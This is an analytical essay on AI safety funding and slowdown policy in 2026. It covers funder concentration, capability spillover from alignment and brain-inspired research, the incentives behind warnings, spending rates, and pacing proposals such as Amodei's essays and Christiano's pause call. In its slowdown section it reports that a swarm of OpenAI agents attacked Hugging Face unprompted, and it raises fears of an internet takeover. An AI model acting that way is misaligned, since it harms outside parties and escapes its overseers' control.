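When funding is concentrated, a good project is more easily overlooked. If one funder has a 40 percent chance of overlooking it, three such funders who judge independently have only about a 6 percent chance of all overlooking it. But funders who rely on the same advisers don't judge independently. Moskovitz's part in SFF's 2026 round is a mixed case. The money comes from the same fortune that pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work through his foundation, Good Ventures, but SFF's assessors help decide where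 it goes.

There is also a case for concentrated funding. A large funder can see most of the proposals in a field, avoid paying twice for the same work and notice approaches no one is working on. Its support can make a new organisation more credible. It may also be right to be cautious, because large sums attract bad projects and even fraud, and one embarrassing grant can damage its other grantees.

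Having more funders also makes it more likely that one of them supports a harmful project. If three independent funders each have a 10 percent chance of approving it by mistake, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one does. This hardly matters for a small mathematics project, where a bad grant mostly wastes money. It matters much more for research that could make AI more powerful, or for a clumsy political campaign that turns officials against the whole subject. It might be sensible to leave ideas that might fail but are harmless to many small donors, and to be more cautious about anything that could do lasting damage.

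Smaller funders are trying to fill the gap. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for early, fast grants and says that most will bring little or no return, but an occasional great success will make up for the rest. But small funds can be slow too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* warns that an established fund, which gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, may be slow to pay because it is in a transitional period.

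### What the money has achieved

Nobody has shown which of these methods produces better research. Astera's AI programme has had its current leader for less than a year, and SFF's 2026 grantees have had their money for a few months at most. The amounts committed and the number of grants measure effort rather than results. SFF has usually given more than it planned, but that shows only that its donors and assessors liked the applications.

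Some grants have clearly paid for influential work. In 2025 SFF recommended about $2 million for the AI Futures Project and $548,000 for METR, and both went on to shape how people think about the deadline in 2026. But METR has other donors and might have done the same work without this grant, so its influence is weak evidence that the S-process works.

The same donor is paying for responses to the deadline and for some of the evidence that the deadline is near. This doesn't make the evidence wrong, and METR had reasons to expect a smaller acceleration than it found. To guard against error, a donor could pay capable sceptics to look for flaws in the forecasts.

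SFF's records could support a better test. Its assessors are free to publish their own scores, so researchers could compare projects that one assessor loved with projects that several moderately liked. They could also follow applicants that narrowly missed a grant. Within a year or two, researchers could check whether the organisations still existed, whether they had finished what they proposed and whether anyone had used the results.

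That would still leave out whether a method keeps a very capable system under control, which is the outcome that matters most for alignment. A funder with a two-year deadline can't wait to find out before making its next grants. It can at least record why it expects each grant to work and what would count as failure, then move money away from approaches that fail by that standard.

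## The costs of acting on urgency, and slowing AI as the alternative

Research that fails usually only wastes money, but AI research can do harm by succeeding. A project meant to solve a problem can also make AI more powerful, which is called capability spillover. This may hasten the transition that made the project urgent.

A well-known example from alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent. It trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This helps models do what people want, but it also makes them worth paying for. In his introduction to Christiano, Wiblin calls it a key technique behind ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into AI.

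Stephen Casper, who is about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, would even halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. In an interview with Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he worries less about extinction than about a few companies using extremely powerful AI to dominate an enfeebled public. Better alignment could make AI more useful to those companies. But they are unlikely to stop building stronger systems just because nobody can align them, so less alignment research might leave them with systems nobody can control.

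### Astera's brain-inspired AI

Astera's AI programme is a harder case because one of its aims is to make AI more capable. McCaleb expects ideas from the brain to make AI systems more efficient and more like humans in how they think and perceive. He also complains that nobody can reliably interpret why today's models make the decisions they do, which makes failures hard to predict or prevent.

Of the reasons for funding this research, greater efficiency is the most likely to backfire. Astera points out that the brain runs on about as much power as a lightbulb. If an AI system came close to that, a company could run far more copies of it on the chips it already owns. Governments would also have more trouble slowing AI down, because small data centres are harder to find than large ones.

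Transparency and safety are better reasons, but so far we can only hope for them. Neuroscientists can't yet read a brain's goals from its activity, and people deceive each other and seize power. A system that thinks more like a person might be easier to understand, or it might share some of these tendencies.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and a reliable way to control it is six, leaving people to get through one year without it. A project that brings control two years nearer and dangerous AI one year nearer would close the gap. If it instead brought control one year nearer and dangerous AI two years nearer, the gap would widen to two years, even though the project had helped with safety.

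Astera's *AGI Program*, an older page, takes a similar view. Astera thought it could be very valuable to learn whether brain-like AI is safer or more dangerous than the alternatives, and promised to weigh the safety implications before releasing code or results. In his February announcement, McCaleb commits the programme to open science and says that distributed work serves AGI better than "locking insights away", but he doesn't repeat that promise. The two policies conflict when a result is important. A frontier laboratory could take a published method for making AI more efficient and ignore whatever Astera had learned about making it safe. Astera could freely publish its work on interpreting models and hold back large efficiency gains until it had assessed their safety implications.

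Defenders of such work often argue that one foundation hardly affects when the transition comes, because companies spend so much more. That is true if scaling transformers will bring about the transition anyway, but McCaleb and George doubt that it will. If they are right, brain-inspired AI could supply the missing idea and bring the transition forward by years. Otherwise, companies will probably reach AGI with transformers before a ten-year programme can offer anything safer.

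The programme would do most for safety if transformers advanced slowly enough for companies to switch to a better design. But companies would want to switch only if the safer system were roughly as capable as its rivals, so some spillover into capabilities is hard to avoid. McCaleb could reply that a safe system in 2032 is better than a dangerous one in 2035. That is true if anyone can tell that the system is safe, so the safety claim needs testing early, while the systems are still weak.

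### Who gains from a warning

In September, Amodei called for slower AI progress while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says the most cynical reading is "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", but he takes Amodei at his word. After the sale had valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, Hot Air published a conservative commentary, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which accuses him of seeking rules that would put his associates in charge of the whole industry.

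Either motive is possible. A warning that AI will soon be enormously powerful can attract investors, and an established company can usually afford regulation better than a new one. But Hot Air overstates its case by describing the outside evaluators as people Anthropic has funded. METR, the evaluator Amodei names, takes no money from AI laboratories, though it has subtler ties to them. According to Mother Jones, one co-author of its report on Anthropic received and declined a job offer from the company during the project, and METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

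A listener can allow for such interests with the same calculation as for tests of alignment methods, by comparing how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true and if it were false. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a sharp transition within three years, and a chief executive who is about to sell shares announces that one is coming. If he would be 80 percent likely to say this if it were true and 60 percent likely if it were false, the funder should raise the estimate only to 25 percent. If the speaker instead has something to lose and is five times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, the funder should raise the estimate to about 56 percent.

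A personal sacrifice is better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and he later pledged to donate his shares, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. He clearly believes this, but in a company with thousands of employees, at least one might believe it and resign even if the evidence were weak.

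Sceptical claims can also serve the interests of those who make them. When OpenAI reported only a small increase in how fast its models were improving, it passed up a chance to impress investors, but it also gave governments less reason to regulate it. The best check is to ask how much of a claim can be verified without trusting the speaker. Nearly all of the claim about the Riemann hypothesis can be, because anyone can run the proof checkers, but much less of METR's report can be, because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence.

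The same question applies to people who ask for research money. A nonprofit that raises more when donors feel hurried has a reason to describe its work as urgent. McCaleb and Chou have less to gain from urgency because they are spending their own money, though a dramatic account of the future may still help them recruit.

### If the deadline is wrong

A funder that rushes will make more mistakes in choosing grants, and applicants will soon learn to say that their work can't wait. Limiting quick decisions to small grants reduces the damage. A funder can pay a team for six months and use that time for slower checks before committing to three years.

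Money spent too early is hard to get back. Cook and Corlouer's model recommended spending 35 percent a year on a hard problem if the median date for AGI was 2030. Ignoring interest, a foundation that spent 5 percent a year would have 77 percent of its money left after five years, but one that followed the model's advice would have only about 12 percent. If the transition then turned out to be another ten years away, it would have little money to act on whatever researchers had learned in the meantime. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that needs the crucial events to happen after 2027, and also any plan that fails without a fallback if they don't happen in 2027. For a foundation, that probably means spending fast but keeping a reserve.

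If 2027 passes without a sharp transition, people who warned of one will also lose some credibility. Mowshowitz compares the fair penalty to what the forecaster Nate Silver would have deserved if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, after he gave Donald Trump a real chance when others gave Trump almost none. The public may judge less carefully, so a funder who told officials there was a 30 percent chance of a transition will have an easier time in 2028 than one who told them it was coming.

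Others object that the subject takes money from people whom AI is harming now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of a 2023 open letter that called for a pause said it ignored present misuse. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin advocacy group, later made the argument more fully in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The paper mentions $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to safety research focused on alignment. It argues that stories about superintelligence draw attention and resources away from problems such as discrimination by algorithms, the treatment of workers who train AI, and the local effects of data centres.

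They blame this partly on arithmetic that multiplies even a small chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, so that no harm to anyone alive can outweigh it. They also complain that forecasters treat personal guesses about AGI as if they were measured frequencies. They think companies like the subject because it lets them look responsible without threatening their profits.

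The argument for urgent funding doesn't need astronomical numbers, though the complaint about arithmetic is fair against anyone who relies on them. Christiano thinks the chance that people lose control of AI in the next year is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and if he is even roughly right, the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. His number is a guess, as he would admit, but a funder who refuses to guess still has to set a budget. The point about companies is weaker now that OpenAI paused training and Anthropic delayed a model over safety in 2026, although these delays lasted weeks. Loi and colleagues also don't show that the $336 million would otherwise have gone to the causes they prefer.

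Loi and colleagues' best point may be that damage to institutions can lead to catastrophe. If AI weakens people's rights and then democracy, governments may be unable to cooperate when they face a larger danger. They also object to treating AGI as inevitable when societies could choose whether and how to build it. This criticism applies to a funder who takes the date of the transition as given and asks only what to finish beforehand, but not to people who want to change the date.

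### Proposals to slow AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the 1,224 signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They warned that automated AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. They also said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

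Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI, although news reports often described the letter as a call for a pause. The limited request made the letter easy to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so signing probably had few downsides for most employees.

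Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that two things had convinced him to slow down. AI had begun to build the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-level access, limits that companies in democratic countries agree on, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, expressed support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

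On 30 November he added an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that it includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would matter most if progress became very fast. Suppose a company needs four months to build each generation. A 90-day wait would stretch that to about seven months, slowing the company to a little over half its original pace. If AI cut the four months to one, each generation would still take about four months with the wait, and the feedback loop could never shorten that to less than 90 days. A company could respond by making each generation a bigger improvement, and enforcing the wait would require someone inside the company to check which models it was using.

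*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI will do a great deal of good. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's place at the front "accelerates the field", but thinks a leading company can do more to pull its rivals toward good practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that this encourages everyone to race on capability as well as safety, and that Anthropic's own safety standards are still far too low. Anthropic's capability spillover is much larger than Astera's.

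In November, Christiano called for a pause in the progress of frontier AI algorithms until security and alignment are good enough to continue. He wants to act now because slowing down later may be much harder. If a laboratory built a very dangerous system and then held it back, a foreign government might steal it, and the laboratory would then be racing against a rival with the same model. The AI Futures Project also wants an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

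### Opposition and the problem of going first

President Trump floated further controls on AI in July, after the Hugging Face attack (Semafor, *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*). By September he was calling warnings about AI exaggerated and blaming "negative forces" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China.

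Trump repeated his opposition on 19 November at a summit in Shenzhen, though reports of his words differ. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has him opposing any form of "robust" regulation, while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports the word as "globalist". The second wording alone would leave more room for an American law, but in both reports he also opposes "anything to control and stifle" the technology.

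Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can act alone, but Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* why it rarely does so for long. While it waits, its rivals can release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down but still refuse to go first.

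AI companies could agree to slow down together, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats this as a risk companies can reduce, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need the government's support. China is another obstacle. Its state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

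The best argument against slowing down is that China might overtake a slower America. Its strength depends on how large the American lead is and on whether China could steal what it can't build. Mowshowitz thinks people worry too much about China catching up by its own efforts and that theft could matter far more. If so, better security would make a slowdown less risky.

### A year gained or a larger portfolio

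A successful slowdown would help every project. Suppose a funder backs 20 attempts at a problem, each of which takes three years and has a 5 percent chance of success. Suppose also that the window for useful work has a 30 percent chance of closing each year. The table shows the chance of solving the problem in time, and how it changes if the funder doubles the number of attempts or if a slowdown gives everyone an extra year before the window can start to close. In the last column, all the attempts share an assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

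| Response | Independent attempts | Attempts that share an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts | 22% | 15% |
| 40 attempts | 30% | 17% |
| 20 attempts and an extra year | 31% | 22% |
| 40 attempts and an extra year | 43% | 24% |

An extra year helps slightly more than doubling the number of independent attempts, and much more if the attempts are likely to fail together. But a funder can buy 20 more attempts directly, while a campaign for delay can only raise the chance of an extra year. To do as much good as 20 more independent attempts, a campaign that cost the same would have to raise the chance of a year's delay by about 84 percentage points. If the delay would benefit ten equally valuable portfolios, the figure falls to about 8 points, and to about 3 if the attempts in each portfolio also share an assumption.

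Even 3 points is a lot for one foundation to claim. The American public largely favours slowing down. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polls in which 67 percent of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 percent too slowly. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Wiblin expects those votes to be hard to get for any strong law. He thinks narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft, could win enough votes. American tax law also penalises private foundations that pay for lobbying, with some exceptions, though they can fund policy research.

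Slowing AI would also do harm. Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and if AI is going to speed up medicine, a year's delay means that more people will die shortly before a cure arrives. Rodriguez replies that a slowdown would apply only to building more powerful systems. Scientists could keep using the existing ones, which she thinks could still transform medicine. That would reduce the harm but not eliminate it, since a better model might find a treatment that today's models can't. A pause may also delay AI less than it seems to, because if companies keep buying chips in the meantime, progress could jump when the pause ends.

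### When the two responses help each other

Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He compares studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology in bacteria. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a delay is worth much more when teams and good tests are already in place. In the table, doubling the number of independent attempts adds about 8 points without a delay and about 11 with one.

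In an interview with Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution, says he thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working once AI surpasses people. The interview also covers neglected lines of research and whether governments should slow AI down while people work out which methods they can trust.

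Some research would make a slowdown easier to achieve. Governments are more likely to agree to limits if they can check that others are keeping them, and a laboratory can hold back a dangerous model only if nobody can steal it. A foundation can fund work on verification and security without waiting for Trump or Xi Jinping to change his mind. Better security is useful even if no agreement is reached.

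The two responses conflict when the research itself advances AI. Christiano's pause would cover progress in frontier algorithms, including a new architecture that beat transformers. McCaleb could support such a pause and keep funding neuroscience, but he couldn't publish Astera's most powerful designs, because he would have to keep them away from the frontier laboratories.
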